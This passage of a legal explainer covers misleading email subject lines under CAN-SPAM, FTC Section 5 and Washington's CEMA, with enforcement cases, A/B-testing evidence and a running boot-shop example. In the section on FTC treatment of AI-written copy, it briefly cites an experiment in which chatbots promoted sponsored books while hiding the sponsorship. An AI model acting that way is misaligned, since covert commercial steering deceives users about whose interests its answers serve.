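- **Likely to mislead.** The standard is a recipient who is "acting reasonably under the circumstances", as in the FTC's general test.
- **Material fact.** The point must matter to the recipient. Congress told courts to apply the same criteria here as under Section 5.
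- **Contents.** The fact must concern "the contents or subject matter of the message".

The knowledge requirement protects some honest mistakes, but not carelessness about facts a company already has. The boot shop set its own sale dates, so if its marketing manager approves "Last day for 20% off" without checking them, a court could easily infer that the shop knew the line was false. A shop whose supplier lied to it about where the boots came from would have a better defence.

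That defence does not protect a sender from an order to stop. Under the Act's enforcement provisions in the U.S. Code, the FTC and the states have to prove knowledge only when they ask for money.

If a subject line falsely announces the last day of a sale and the email repeats the claim, the shop might rely on the last part of the rule and argue that the line accurately reflects the contents. This would do little to protect the shop, because the Act still lets the FTC use Section 5 against deceptive email.

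| Who can sue over subject lines | Maximum the court can award |
|---|---|
| The FTC | $53,088 per email |
| State attorneys general and agencies | $250 per email, up to $2 million |
| Internet access providers harmed by a pattern of violations | $25 per email, up to $1 million |
| People who receive the email | They cannot sue under this Act |

States and internet providers can claim their actual losses instead if those are higher, and a court can triple the award for a deliberate violation. Other federal agencies enforce the Act against some businesses, including banks and airlines.

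The FTC's figure comes from its compliance guide for businesses. The FTC last raised the figure in January 2025 and did not make the usual increase for inflation in 2026. The White House budget office (OMB) cancelled that year's adjustments because a gap in government funding left it without the necessary price data, as its *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026* explains.

For the boot shop's 50,000 emails, the theoretical maximum penalty is about $2.7 billion, which no court would impose on a shop of that size. The limits on state claims are more realistic. A court can also reduce a state's damages if the sender had commercially reasonable procedures to prevent violations. This gives companies a financial reason to check winning subject lines against the facts before sending them.

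CAN-SPAM allows a company to email people who never asked to hear from it, provided that it tells them how to opt out, stops within ten business days of a request, gives its postal address and makes clear that the message is an ad. The last requirement does not apply if the recipient agreed in advance to get the emails. In advice to businesses, an FTC attorney explains that the ad disclosure does not have to appear in the subject line.

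The Act covers only commercial email, which generally excludes political fundraising, so this rule did not apply to the campaigns that used a fake "Re:" in 2020. CAN-SPAM overrides most state laws on commercial email but lets states ban false and deceptive messages, which allowed customers to sue Old Navy in Washington State.

### How would five subject lines fare?

The boot shop's sale covers six of its 40 styles and has 11 days left. The table applies the legal test to five subject lines the shop could use. No court has ruled on these lines, so the results are predictions.

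| Subject line | Likely to mislead a reasonable reader? | About something material? | Probable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Puddles ahead: six waterproof boots, 20% off" | No, if the shop has evidence that the boots are waterproof | Yes | Lawful |
| "We did something to six of our boots" | Probably not, because it makes no definite claim | Doubtful | Lawful |
| "20% off boots" | Perhaps, if many readers expect most boots to be on sale | Yes, the price | Uncertain |
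| "Re: your order" | Yes, about what the email contains | Yes, it affects whether people open it | Deceptive |
| "Last day for 20% off" | Yes | Yes, it affects when people buy | Deceptive |

The curiosity line is probably lawful, although it is clickbait by Aperstein and colleagues' standard. The FTC objects to an omission only if it leaves people with a false belief, and this line mostly makes them curious.

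"20% off boots" is the hardest case. In a lawsuit over a "free gift" subject line from the department store Bloomingdale's, a Maryland court held that a promotional subject line need not list "every conceivable limitation on an offer". According to the *Email Marketing Webinar*, the court added that omitting a meaningful limitation does not by itself make a subject line misleading. Customers cannot sue under CAN-SPAM, so the case did not interpret that Act, but the same question arises under it.

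The boot shop's subject line leaves out more than an ordinary condition, since 85% of its styles are not on sale. The FTC could settle the matter by showing people the subject line in a survey and asking how many of the shop's boots they thought were cheaper. If a substantial share answered "most of them", the shop would probably lose the case.

In an example from the FTC's guide that resembles the fake reply, a company sends an email with the subject line "Your Account Statement" that opens with a sales pitch and mentions the customer's order only at the end. The FTC would probably treat this as a commercial message that must follow all of CAN-SPAM's rules. The boot shop's subject line, "Re: your order", is worse because the email does not mention an order at all.

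### What did the early cases punish?

The first subject-line cases involved much more blatant deception than the boot shop's.

| Company | Example from its emails or ads | What the FTC alleged | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jumpstart Technologies (2006) | "Happy Valentine's Day" | Made ads look like messages from friends | $900,000 |
| Adteractive (2007) | "Test and keep this Flat-Screen TV" | Hid the cost of "free" gifts | $650,000 |
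| Member Source Media (2008) | "Congratulations. You've won an iPod Video Player" | Hid the cost of "free" gifts | $200,000 |
| ValueClick (2008) | "CONGRATULATIONS! Select your FREE Plasma TV" | Hid the cost of "free" gifts, and failed to protect customers' data | $2.9 million |

Jumpstart offered people free cinema tickets in exchange for the email addresses of five or more friends. According to the FTC, the company then emailed those friends with the participant's address in the "from" line, so they opened the emails thinking someone they knew had sent them. This also got some of the emails past spam filters.

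The other three companies ran versions of the same scheme. At Adteractive, a consumer who clicked on an offer for a free laptop first gave her personal details and then had to take part in offers from three groups. *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Jon Leibowitz* (2007) explains that the first two groups contained modest purchases. She discovered only after completing them that the last group required something like a car loan or several new credit cards. Many people would give up at that point, having already paid for the earlier offers.

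The FTC charged Adteractive under both laws, for the misleading subject lines and for failing to disclose what the gifts would cost. It did the same with Member Source Media and ValueClick. The CAN-SPAM charges allowed the FTC to seek fines, which it generally cannot do for a first violation of Section 5 alone.

Leibowitz voted against the Adteractive settlement because he thought the penalty was too low to deter anyone. The company reportedly took in more than $115 million a year, so the $650,000 penalty was about two days' revenue. He could not give all his reasons because the number of emails and the financial details were confidential.

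All four companies settled without admitting they had broken the law. The cases therefore confirm that the FTC will act when a subject line promises a prize that people have to pay for, but they give little guidance on curiosity gaps or incomplete descriptions of a sale.

There seems to be no published count of how often the FTC has enforced the subject-line rule since 2008. Its 2015 policy on ad formats cites a case from that year against the company Sale Slash over emails with deceptive sender and subject information. In 2023, the FTC charged Publishers Clearing House, which runs sweepstakes, with practices that included misleading subject lines. One was "High Priority Doc. W-34 Issued", according to Mondaq's *FTC Secures $18.5 Million Settlement with Publishers Clearing House*. The company had invented the name "W-34", which resembles that of a tax form, and the email did not mention any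 such document.

Publishers Clearing House agreed to pay $18.5 million in refunds. The FTC also accused it of making older and poorer people think that buying products would improve their chances of winning, so we can't tell from the payment how seriously the agency took the subject lines. CBS News reports that nearly 282,000 people received refunds, or about $65 each on average, and that the company disagreed with the FTC's claims.

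Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Gets Record Penalty in CAN-SPAM Enforcement Action* describes the largest CAN-SPAM penalty on record, the $2.95 million that Verkada, a security camera company, agreed to pay in 2024. Verkada had sent emails without an unsubscribe option or a postal address and ignored people who asked it to stop. The penalty did not involve misleading subject lines. An investigator can verify in seconds that an unsubscribe link is missing, but must judge what readers would believe to decide whether a subject line is misleading.

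### How does the FTC treat copy that AI wrote?

Neither Section 5 nor CAN-SPAM has a separate standard for copy written by AI. The FTC warns companies in its guide that they cannot escape responsibility by hiring another firm to handle their email. By the same logic, a shop that sends an email with a false deadline is responsible for it even if a language model wrote it. An agency that sends the email for the shop may also be liable.

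Reviews are subject to a stricter rule, adopted by the FTC in 2024, which bans fake consumer reviews and testimonials, including AI-written reviews attributed to people who do not exist. The boot shop could use a language model to write "Six waterproof boots, 20% off", but not to write a review from an invented customer called Sarah who wore the boots all winter. National Law Review's *How the FTC Calculates Monetary Civil Penalties for Rule Violations* (2026) lists this rule among those that allow the FTC to seek up to $53,088 per violation.

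The FTC's most direct action against an AI writing tool was its September 2024 case against Rytr, whose writing assistant included a feature for generating reviews. The FTC alleged that the feature turned a few words from a user into a detailed review, with specific claims that the user had never supplied. The settlement barred Rytr from selling any service for generating reviews, but it did not last. Two of the five commissioners had dissented, including Andrew Ferguson, who later became chairman.

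In December 2025, under Ferguson, the FTC set aside its order against Rytr. It concluded that the original complaint had not established a violation of Section 5 and that the order unduly burdened innovation in AI. The 2024 majority thought that Rytr had supplied the means of deception, while the later commission objected to condemning a tool because some people might misuse it. Despite the reversal, a business that publishes fake reviews still breaks the FTC's rule against them.

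In a policy proposed in July 2026, the FTC argued that an AI company could deceive consumers by distorting its system's answers to serve undisclosed ideological goals (FTC, 2026). Most of the agency's earlier work on AI had concerned exaggerated claims about what products could do, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026). In the proposal, the FTC also argues that Section 5 overrides conflicting state laws on AI, with Colorado's as the main example.

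Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) describes the target more broadly, as undisclosed objectives that differ from what users request or reasonably expect. A commercial objective could fit that description. An example would be a real company using the chatbots from Salvi and colleagues' experiment that promoted sponsored books and hid the sponsorship. The FTC could probably act against such a company without a new policy. It already treats search engines as deceptive if they hide that advertisers paid for some results, because people expect impartial rankings.

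The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, asked the FTC to withdraw the proposal. EFF (2026) argued that the proposal would violate the First Amendment by letting the agency decide which AI answers are accurate enough, that it exceeds the FTC's powers under Section 5, and that its vagueness would help officials put improper pressure on AI companies.

The FTC's proposed policy would treat accidental errors differently from deliberate distortion. Hallucinations would not raise a Section 5 concern by themselves, because they result from technical limits rather than design decisions, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation* (2026). That would help the developer of a model that wrongly describes the boots as Italian. It would presumably not help the shop if it put the claim in a subject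 line, because an advertiser needs a reasonable basis for what it tells customers.

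## What have companies' own test results shown in enforcement cases?

Credit Karma allegedly tested a misleading claim against a more cautious one, found that the misleading claim got more clicks, and kept using it. The test results became part of the FTC's case against the company. The FTC's cases against the dating company Match and against Amazon also drew on internal figures that businesses rarely publish.

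Most of this information comes from FTC complaints, which contain allegations rather than proven facts. All three companies settled without admitting to breaking the law. Amazon was the only one of the three that a court found to have broken the law, and that ruling covered only one part of the case.

### Why did Credit Karma call people "pre-approved"?

Credit Karma lets people monitor their credit scores and advertises credit cards to them. The FTC's *In the Matter of Credit Karma, LLC* (2022) covers the company's claims from February 2018 to April 2021 that members were "pre-approved" for certain cards. Credit Karma made these claims by email, on its website and in its app. One email had the subject line "You're pre-approved for this Amex Card".

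According to the FTC, the card companies had not approved these people. For many of the offers, they refused almost a third of those who applied. Some applicants had disqualifying problems such as a bankruptcy. Credit Karma held more than 2,500 pieces of data on each member, including credit and income information, so it could probably have predicted some of the refusals. Applicants lost time, and the credit check a card company runs before deciding often lowered their credit scores too.

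In Credit Karma's A/B tests, "pre-approved" got more clicks than a message telling members their odds of approval were "Excellent". The FTC blacked out the size of the gain in its public complaint, but quoted an internal Credit Karma document that attributed the result to the "certainty" the claim gave people.

This is the clearest known case of a test selecting a misleading claim. The test compared the two claims directly, and the company recorded that the winner did better because it conveyed certainty, though no such certainty existed.

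The complaint gives no date for the tests, so they may have led Credit Karma to adopt the claim or only confirmed a choice it had already made. The losing message, which described applicants' odds as excellent, may also have been inaccurate, because odds aren't excellent if a card company refuses almost a third of applicants.

Credit Karma did qualify the claim. Below the "Apply now" button in one email, it said that approval was not guaranteed but that 90% of pre-approved applicants got the card. The FTC alleged that the 90% figure was also false or unsupported. A footnote more than 20 lines below the first "Apply now" link defined "pre-approved" as meeting certain criteria set by American Express. Many customers evidently did not understand the term that way, though someone familiar with credit marketing might have. In its training materials, Credit Karma warned support staff to expect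 the question "I was declined for a pre-approved credit card offer .... How is that possible?!?!?!" One support employee told a frustrated customer, "If all you have is a good chance then we should call it that."

The same message might have won if Credit Karma had counted approved cards instead of clicks. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Credit Karma sends each message to 10,000 members and the card company refuses 30% of applicants in both groups.

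| | "Excellent" odds | "Pre-approved" |
|---|---|---|
| People who apply | 400 | 500 |
| People who get the card | 280 | 350 |
| People the card company refuses | 120 | 150 |

"Pre-approved" does better on applications and on cards issued, and looks worse only if someone counts the people it disappointed. The FTC alleged that Credit Karma knew these offers were profitable, so the misleading claim might also have won a test that measured profit.

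The FTC's five commissioners voted unanimously to bring the case and accept a settlement. Credit Karma paid $3 million, and the FTC later sent more than $2.5 million of it to 50,994 people, about $50 each. Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *More than $2.5M in refunds sent* (2024) quotes the company's chief legal officer, who said Credit Karma "fundamentally" disagreed with the allegations and had already stopped using the terms in question.

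### What can a test result prove?

Credit Karma's A/B tests were good evidence that "pre-approved" affected what customers did, but they could not prove the claim was misleading. For that, the FTC relied on refused applications, customer complaints and the company's own training materials.

Notes about a test can also show what a company knew, which matters when the FTC seeks fines under the CAN-SPAM Act. A company would struggle to defend an internal note saying that a subject line won because readers believed something false. The FTC did not charge Credit Karma under that Act, although some of the claims appeared in subject lines.

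The final order in the FTC's *In the Matter of Credit Karma, LLC*, issued in January 2023, lets the company continue testing. For five years, Credit Karma must create records of any A/B tests, surveys, interviews or other user research about its approval claims, and it must keep each record for five years. It has 30 days to hand over the records after a written request from the FTC. It must also have a reasonable basis for anything it tells people about their chances of approval. The order does not require it to test whether people understand what it tells them.

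The law firm Venable (2022) saw the record-keeping requirement as a sign that the FTC treats test results as evidence of misconduct or bad motive, and called this potentially worrying. Companies may write down less about why a message won. They might also avoid asking customers what they understood, because the FTC could later use a bad answer against them. But test records can also help a company. If the boot shop surveyed readers of "20% off boots" and found that nearly all expected only a few styles to be on sale, it would have good evidence that the line was not misleading.

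### How did scammers' messages sell Match subscriptions?

Match.com let people create a profile for free but made them pay to read messages from other users. When a non-paying user received a message, Match automatically sent an email encouraging them to subscribe. In one version, Match told the recipient that she had caught a man's eye and asked whether he might be "the one".

The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Relief* (2019) alleged that in some months between 2013 and 2016, more than half of the "favorites" and first instant messages that Match users received came from accounts the company had identified as fraudulent. A typical scammer posed as a suitor, won the user's trust and then asked for money.

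Match used software to flag suspicious accounts. According to the FTC, it held back emails from flagged accounts to paying subscribers until it had reviewed them, but delivered emails from those accounts to non-paying users immediately, with an advertisement for a subscription. The company later confirmed that about 88% of the accounts whose messages it had held back were fraudulent. Users who paid to read one of these messages found either a message from a scammer or, if Match had already deleted the account, a notice that the profile was "unavailable".

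Match's analysis also found that, between June 2016 and May 2018, people bought 499,691 subscriptions within 24 hours of receiving an advertisement about a fraudulent message. In roughly the same period, about 2.25 million non-paying users received emails that Match would have held back from subscribers. More than 250,000 of these users, or one in nine, subscribed within a day.

These figures do not come from an A/B test, and they overstate the effect of the fraudulent messages. Some of these people would have subscribed that day anyway, and others may have also received a genuine message. Match could have measured the effect properly by holding back the advertisements for a random half of the flagged messages and comparing the two groups. But the company could still tell from the count that many of its new customers had just seen a false sign of romantic interest.

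Match disputed the FTC's account, saying the agency had misrepresented internal emails and relied on "cherry-picked data", according to MediaPost's *Judge Throws Out Key FTC Claims Against Match.com*.

No court decided whether the emails were deceptive. In March 2022, a federal judge in Texas dismissed the two claims about them under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which generally protects online services from liability for what their users post. Advertising Law Updates' *Court Says Section 230 Immunity Bars Certain FTC False Advertising Claims* explains that the judge held that the harmful content was the scammer's message, which Match had not written. He considered the automatic emails neutral tools for passing on what users had sent. The docket on PacerMonitor shows that he dismissed the claims with prejudice, so the FTC could not bring them again in that court. Mealey's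 *Judge Again Dismisses 2 FTC Claims Against Match As Barred* (2022) reports that he dismissed the same claims against a Match subsidiary that August.

This reasoning has limits. Match itself wrote the words "he's expressed interest in you", and it had information suggesting that they were often false. In a separate 2024 case, an Ohio appeals court rejected Match Group's Section 230 defence for its own marketing claims, according to Goldman's *Quick Links from the Past Year, Part 7 (Section 230)*. A company that had a language model write a more enticing description of each admirer would be adding more content of its own, which would make the defence harder to use.

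Match settled the rest of the case in August 2025 for $14 million. Bloomberg Law's *Match Group to Pay $14 Million to Resolve FTC Deception Suit* (2025) reports that the company admitted no liability. The settlement covers a subscription guarantee, billing disputes and a difficult cancellation process, so the payment doesn't measure how much harm the romantic emails did.

Match's guarantee promised six free months to subscribers who did not "meet someone special" in their first six. The FTC alleged that Match hid the conditions, such as having to claim the free months during the last week. Between 2013 and 2016, people bought nearly 2.5 million subscriptions with this guarantee, but Match gave out only 32,438 free extensions, about one for every 77 subscriptions. Some customers presumably did meet someone, but Match charged nearly a million of the guarantee's buyers for another six months.

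### What if the company invents the messages?

NGL, an app popular with teenagers, allegedly went further than Match. Users posted a link on social media inviting friends to send them anonymous messages. In July 2024, the FTC and the Los Angeles District Attorney's Office alleged that NGL itself had sent many of the messages. Its software generated questions that seemed to come from someone the user knew, some of which hinted at romantic interest. The app then offered clues about the sender for as much as $9.99 a week.

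NGL agreed to pay $5 million and to stop offering the app to anyone under 18. The deception was simple, since there was no sender to reveal. Like the boot shop's "Re: your order", the messages relied on people assuming that somebody had written to them personally, but NGL's users could not find out otherwise by opening the message. A language model could make such messages much more convincing by basing them on a user's public posts.

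### Why did Amazon reject clearer sign-up screens?

Amazon's case shows how a clearer design can look like a failure in a test. Amazon Prime, a subscription that offers faster delivery, films and other benefits, had more than 200 million members when Fortune (2023) reported on the FTC's lawsuit. The case is mostly about web page design, but the wording of the buttons also mattered.

The FTC's *Amended Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, Monetary Relief* (2023) describes a page that appeared before shoppers could finish an order. In one version from 2018, a large orange button read "Get FREE Two-Day Shipping". Clicking it started a free trial of Amazon Prime, even if the shopper then abandoned the order, and the trial became a paid subscription unless the shopper cancelled. To refuse, the shopper had to find a small blue link that read "No thanks, I do not want fast, free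 shipping". The price appeared in small print at the bottom of the page.

Amazon's own research found that many people had joined Prime by accident. In early 2019, it surveyed people who had cancelled, and some said they had never meant to join. In September 2020, it estimated how many current members did not know they had subscribed. Both figures are redacted in the public complaint.

The company judged the team that ran Prime by the number of subscribers, a proxy metric that includes accidental members as well as willing ones. Suppose that out of every 1,000 shoppers, 80 join on purpose and 20 by accident. With a clearer page, nobody joins by accident, and five more people join because they now understand the offer. Customers are better off, but sign-ups in the test fall 15%, from 100 to 85.

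According to the FTC, Amazon's managers faced this kind of result and chose the option that brought more subscribers. At a meeting in June 2019, one executive allegedly told staff not to fix accidental sign-ups unless they could do it without losing subscribers. An internal memo concluded that "clarifying" the sign-up process was not the "right approach" because it would cause a "shock" to the business. In December 2020, executives allegedly reversed changes that would have helped prevent accidental sign-ups. One employee complained that colleagues celebrated the gains from changing a headline's colour while "we are not even telling customers what they are signing up for".

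Cancelling was harder than joining. Amazon called the cancellation process "Iliad", after Homer's long poem about the Trojan War. The FTC described it as four pages, six clicks and fifteen options, according to GALA, an alliance of advertising lawyers. Employees studied the process and developed simpler versions, but the FTC alleged that executives slowed or rejected these versions because they would hurt the company's results. Amazon simplified the process for at least some subscribers shortly before the FTC sued in June 2023.

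In September 2025, Judge John Chun ruled that Amazon had violated a federal law on online subscriptions by collecting customers' billing details before telling them Prime's terms. He left it to the trial to decide whether the pages had tricked people. Days after the trial began, Amazon settled for $2.5 billion, with $1 billion as a penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds. It also had to give customers a clear button for declining Prime. The payment was one of the largest in the FTC's history, but equalled about five weeks of Prime's subscription fees, which the complaint put at $25 billion a year.

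The boot shop's marketing manager approved a false deadline because nobody checked the sale dates. If the FTC's account is right, Amazon's executives had done research that revealed the problem and kept the design anyway. Better measurement would not have been enough, because the company's managers still judged success by the number of subscribers.

### Do these designs work in a controlled experiment?

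The FTC's files contain few exact measurements of effects, so experiments by independent researchers are valuable. The legal scholars Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz ran the best-known ones and described them in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2021). In the first, nearly 2,000 US adults completed a survey about privacy and were then told that they were about to join an identity-theft protection plan, which would be free at first and later have a monthly fee. The participants did not know the plan was fake when they decided whether to accept it.

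The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three designs. The control group could simply accept or decline. In the mild version, the screen recommended accepting, and people who wanted to decline had to confirm that they did not want to protect their data and then give a reason. The aggressive version added screens about identity theft that people had to sit through before they could decline.

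| Design | People who accepted the plan |
|---|---|
| Simple choice | 11.3% |
| Mild dark patterns | 25.8% |
| Aggressive dark patterns | 41.9% |

The aggressive version got the most sign-ups but made people angry, while the mild version more than doubled sign-ups without a similar backlash. This weakens the argument that deceptive companies' reputations will suffer, since customers may not resent a design they barely notice. The mild version also worked better on people with less education. Raising the monthly price from $8.99 to $38.99 did not significantly change how many people accepted.

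A second experiment, with more than 3,700 people, tested the techniques separately. Hiding information, asking confusing questions and making it hard to refuse worked best. Hiding information and making it hard to refuse resemble what the FTC alleged about Amazon. Messages telling people to act immediately did not increase sign-ups. This is some evidence that the boot shop's false deadline would not sell more boots, although people deciding whether to open an email may react differently from people choosing a subscription.

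Luguri and Strahilevitz chose their designs because they expected them to work. Their results show how strongly such designs can affect people's choices, but not how often companies use them or whether a company would arrive at them through ordinary testing.

### How common is this?

Enforcement cases cannot show how often companies use a misleading message that wins a test, because the FTC investigates companies it already suspects. Suppose 1,000 companies test a misleading message and find that it wins. 900 of them reject it, 100 use it, and the FTC sues three of those 100. Every company in the FTC's files will have used the message, although nine in ten rejected it. The files will also lack tests in which an honest message won, because those tests give the FTC no reason to sue.

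The FTC also has reason to prefer cases with incriminating documents. Its cases therefore probably overrepresent companies that knew they were misleading customers, and underrepresent companies like the boot shop, where a false claim wins a test and nobody notices that it is false. Such accidental cases may be more common, especially when a language model writes the drafts, but they leave no memo explaining why the message won.

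To estimate how often testing selects misleading claims, someone would need to examine tests from companies that nobody suspects. The FTC could do this, because US law lets it demand information from businesses for research without accusing them of wrongdoing. It could ask a random sample of retailers for a year of email tests, compare each subject line with the offer inside, and count how often a misleading line won and how often the company then used it.

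## How do Washington State, the European Union and Britain draw the line?

Washington State, the European Union and Britain would all forbid the boot shop's false deadline, but for different reasons. In Washington, anyone who receives a misleading subject line can sue, even without opening the email. Under EU and British consumer law, whether a message is legal depends mostly on whether it would probably change an ordinary customer's decision. The EU's AI Act bans manipulation only when it causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to, and few subject lines could cause that much harm.

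### What did the court decide about Old Navy?

Washington passed its Commercial Electronic Mail Act (CEMA) in 1998, when many people paid for internet access by the minute. The Act bans sending state residents commercial emails that contain "false or misleading information in the subject line".

Two customers, Roxann Brown and Michelle Smith, sued the clothing retailer Old Navy under this rule. They complained about subject lines that announced the end of a 50% discount when it continued for days, and about "today only" offers that lasted longer. Old Navy replied that the Act bans only subject lines that hide the fact that an email is an advertisement. A federal court had accepted that reading in a 2023 case against another retailer. The federal judge in the Old Navy case asked the state's highest court to settle the question.

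On 17 April 2025, the Washington Supreme Court ruled five to four in *Brown v. Old Navy, LLC* that any false or misleading information in the subject line of a commercial email breaks the law, rejecting Old Navy's reading. Justice González, writing for the majority, relied on the text of the statute, which contains no exception for emails that are obviously ads. He added that people see the sender's name and subject line first when deciding whether to delete a message, so the legislature had good reason to require the truth there.

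Old Navy objected that a false statement in the subject line would cost $500 per email, while the same statement in the body would cost only the customer's actual losses. It also warned of liability in the billions. González answered that the legislature could single out subject lines, and that a company faces such liability only if it breaks the law.

Justice Madsen, dissenting, argued that the majority had read the rule out of context. The rule is in the same sentence as a ban on disguising who sent an email, and a witness who supported the bill in 1998 complained about subject lines such as "Hi There!" and "Your Business Records". Both facts suggest that legislators wanted to stop ads from posing as personal or business messages. Washington also had a general law against deceptive advertising, so legislators had less need for a second one.

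The majority agreed with an earlier ruling that courts should judge "the subject line alone". Madsen also saw a practical problem with this, because nobody can tell whether a subject line is misleading without comparing it with something. The majority's position makes sense if courts compare the line with the facts about the sale instead of the rest of the email. The boot shop's "Last day for 20% off" would then count as misleading even if the body repeated the false deadline.

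The boot shop's "Re: your order" would break the law under either reading because it disguises an ad. "Last day for 20% off" and "Italian-made boots" would break it only under the majority's reading.

The court also addressed exaggeration, which the federal judge had not asked about. Old Navy feared lawsuits over phrases like "Best Deals of the Year" if a better sale came later. The court said that the Act does not prohibit puffery, which includes opinions and hyperbole, and that such a phrase does not become false because prices later fall. It contrasted puffery with facts that customers rely on, such as an offer's price, terms and duration. "The best boots you'll ever wear" is therefore safe, but "20% off boots" is riskier because it concerns the terms of a sale that covers only six of the shop's 40 styles.

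### What happened to other retailers?

The ruling led to many more lawsuits. Steve Levine, who edits a website about class actions, counts eight cases under the Act before the Old Navy decision and roughly 80 to 100 since. His *Nike, Macy's, and Old Navy Email Lawsuits* lists false time limits as the most common allegation. *CEMA-ingly Endless Litigation* (Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues, 2026) gives a more exact count of 105 by 17 April 2026. Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues are lawyers who defend retailers in more than a dozen of these cases.

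Many of the disputed lines closely resemble the boot shop's. Law360's *A Look At The Wave Of 2025 Email Marketing Suits In Wash* describes a complaint alleging that Discount Tire announced the "LAST DAY to save on Cooper and Goodyear tires!" in a subject line, then used the same one the next day. In another complaint, the cosmetics chain Ulta allegedly announced the last day of a half-price offer, then sent an email the next day extending the offer and calling the extension the "LAST Chance".

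The best-known settlement so far is Costco's. The Daily Chronicle's *Costco to pay Washington state shoppers $14M to settle lawsuit* reports that a county judge approved a payment of more than $14 million over emails sent between June 2021 and July 2026. About three million shoppers were eligible, and 313,275 made valid claims. The payment works out to less than $5 per eligible shopper, or about $45 per valid claim before any legal fees.

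Other companies are still fighting lawsuits over their marketing emails. In April 2026, the underwear maker Hanes failed to end a case about "LAST DAY!" emails (Levine, 2026, *Hanes Email Lawsuit Over 'LAST DAY!' Subject Lines*). It tried again, citing new rulings from state courts, but the federal judge decided that those rulings did not control the case (Law360, *Hanes Loses Latest Bid To Escape Suit Over Marketing Emails*). Nike lost a similar motion in federal court in January. A state judge has since rejected its argument that a customer had not adequately explained why its emails were false (Law360, *Nike Loses Bid To End Suit Over Misleading Email Promos*). Judges assume at this stage that the customer's allegations are true, so none of these rulings establishes that Hanes or Nike misled anyone.

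Sheridan and colleagues object that, as far as they know, no plaintiff in any of the cases claims to have read the emails. They also describe a hearing at which a legislator asked an opponent of reform to name one subject line that carried no risk of a lawsuit, and she could not. Both complaints come from one side's lawyers, but the first identifies a real weakness. If nobody read a subject line, it deceived nobody, and the main argument for penalizing it is deterrence.

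### What did the 2026 amendment change?

The Washington State Legislature responded within a year with *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2274* (2026), which cuts the damages from $500 per email to $100, or the recipient's actual losses if those are higher. The bill also adds a requirement that the sender knew the subject line was false or misleading, or that the circumstances fairly imply that it knew. The federal CAN-SPAM Act uses almost the same wording.

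The amendment applies to every lawsuit filed on or after 11 June 2026, regardless of when the company sent the email. Cases filed earlier continue under the old rules. Lawyers for customers rushed to file before that date, according to Arnold & Porter's *Washington State's CEMA Amendment* (2026).

Suppose the boot shop sends "Last day for 20% off" once to 100,000 Washington residents.

| | Lawsuit filed before 11 June 2026 | Lawsuit filed on or after 11 June 2026 |
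|---|---|---|
| Damages per email | $500 | $100 |
| Total for 100,000 emails | $50 million | $10 million |
| Total if a court tripled the damages | $150 million | $30 million |

Customers' lawyers argue for the last row because violating CEMA also counts as violating the state's general consumer law, which allows triple damages. Sheridan and colleagues disagree that it applies.

Even the lower amount is far more than the shop could gain. In the earlier example where readers hurry to buy, the false deadline produced 160 extra sales per 50,000 emails, or 320 per 100,000. If the shop earns $40 on each pair, the lie is worth $12,800. A one-in-750 chance of paying $10 million would be enough to wipe that out on average. Settlements cost much less than the theoretical maximum, but at Costco's rate of about $4.67 per eligible person, the shop would still pay around $467,000. (Costco's rate covers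 five years of emails, and the shop's gain comes from just one.)

The knowledge requirement matters most for honest mistakes. Under the old rule, a shop whose supplier had lied about where the boots came from could owe $500 for every email calling them Italian. That shop now has a defence, as it does under CAN-SPAM, but a shop that never checked its own sale dates probably does not. A shop that meant to end its sale on Sunday but extended it on Monday because business was good also has a much stronger case than before. If it does this every week, a court could infer that it never meant to keep the deadline.

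The Washington State Legislature considered narrower versions of the law. *House Bill 2274* (2026), the original proposal, would have required the misleading fact to be material to the customer's purchase. *Substitute House Bill 2274* (2026) would have reversed the Old Navy decision by limiting the ban to subject lines that hide an email's commercial nature, and would have restricted damages to people who had reviewed the email. The final law includes none of these limits, so someone who never opened the email with the false deadline can still claim $100. In *CEMA-ingly Endless Litigation Meets Legislative Limits* (2026), K&L Gates expects retailers to lobby for further changes in the next session.

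### Does federal law override Washington's?

Retailers argue that CAN-SPAM, the federal law on commercial email, preempts (displaces) Washington's law. Congress wanted a single national standard but made an exception for state laws that prohibit "falsity or deception". The dispute is about how much this exception covers.

The retailers read CAN-SPAM's exception narrowly. They rely on *Gordon v. Virtumundo*, a 2009 decision by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The court held that CAN-SPAM preempted a man's CEMA claims over emails from fanciful domain names because the names fell outside the exception. Nike went further, arguing that Congress meant to preserve only traditional fraud claims, which usually require victims to show that the false statement was important and that they relied on it. CEMA does not require them to show either.

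Judge Robart rejected this defence in the Nike case. Faegre Drinker's *Federal Court Upholds Washington State Commercial Electronic Mail Act* explains that he found no mention of fraud in the exception. He also distinguished *Virtumundo*, which was about how senders identify themselves rather than subject lines. A judge rejected the same defence from the shoe company Skechers in May 2026, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *No Easy Walkaway* (2026). Arnold & Porter found that federal trial courts had ruled against preemption every time, but no appeals court had yet decided the question.

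The trial courts' reading fits the words of the exception better, especially for a false deadline, because deadlines matter to buyers. The retailers have a stronger argument about trivial errors. If the boot shop wrote "20% off 41 styles" when the sale covered 40, the line would be false but would hardly deceive anyone in a way that mattered. CAN-SPAM would not penalize it, and if one state could penalize it anyway, the national standard would mean little.

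Retailers have also argued that the law interferes unconstitutionally with trade between states. According to Kelley Drye's *Update on the Wave of CEMA Lawsuits (February 2026)* (2026), the only burden the retailer in one case could identify was having to find out where its recipients live. The court pointed out that a company with accurate subject lines would not need to know where they live.

The appeal now before the Ninth Circuit, *Montes*, concerns a different problem: standing, the requirement that anyone suing in federal court has suffered a concrete injury. In December 2025, a federal judge ruled that a customer suing over subject lines had not shown one, as Frankfurt Kurnit's *Washington's Courts and Legislature Are Pushing Back* explains. Another ruling suggests that receiving an unlawful email may be enough, according to Inside Privacy's *Washington Anti-Spam Law Decision Addresses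 Article III Standing in CEMA Cases*.

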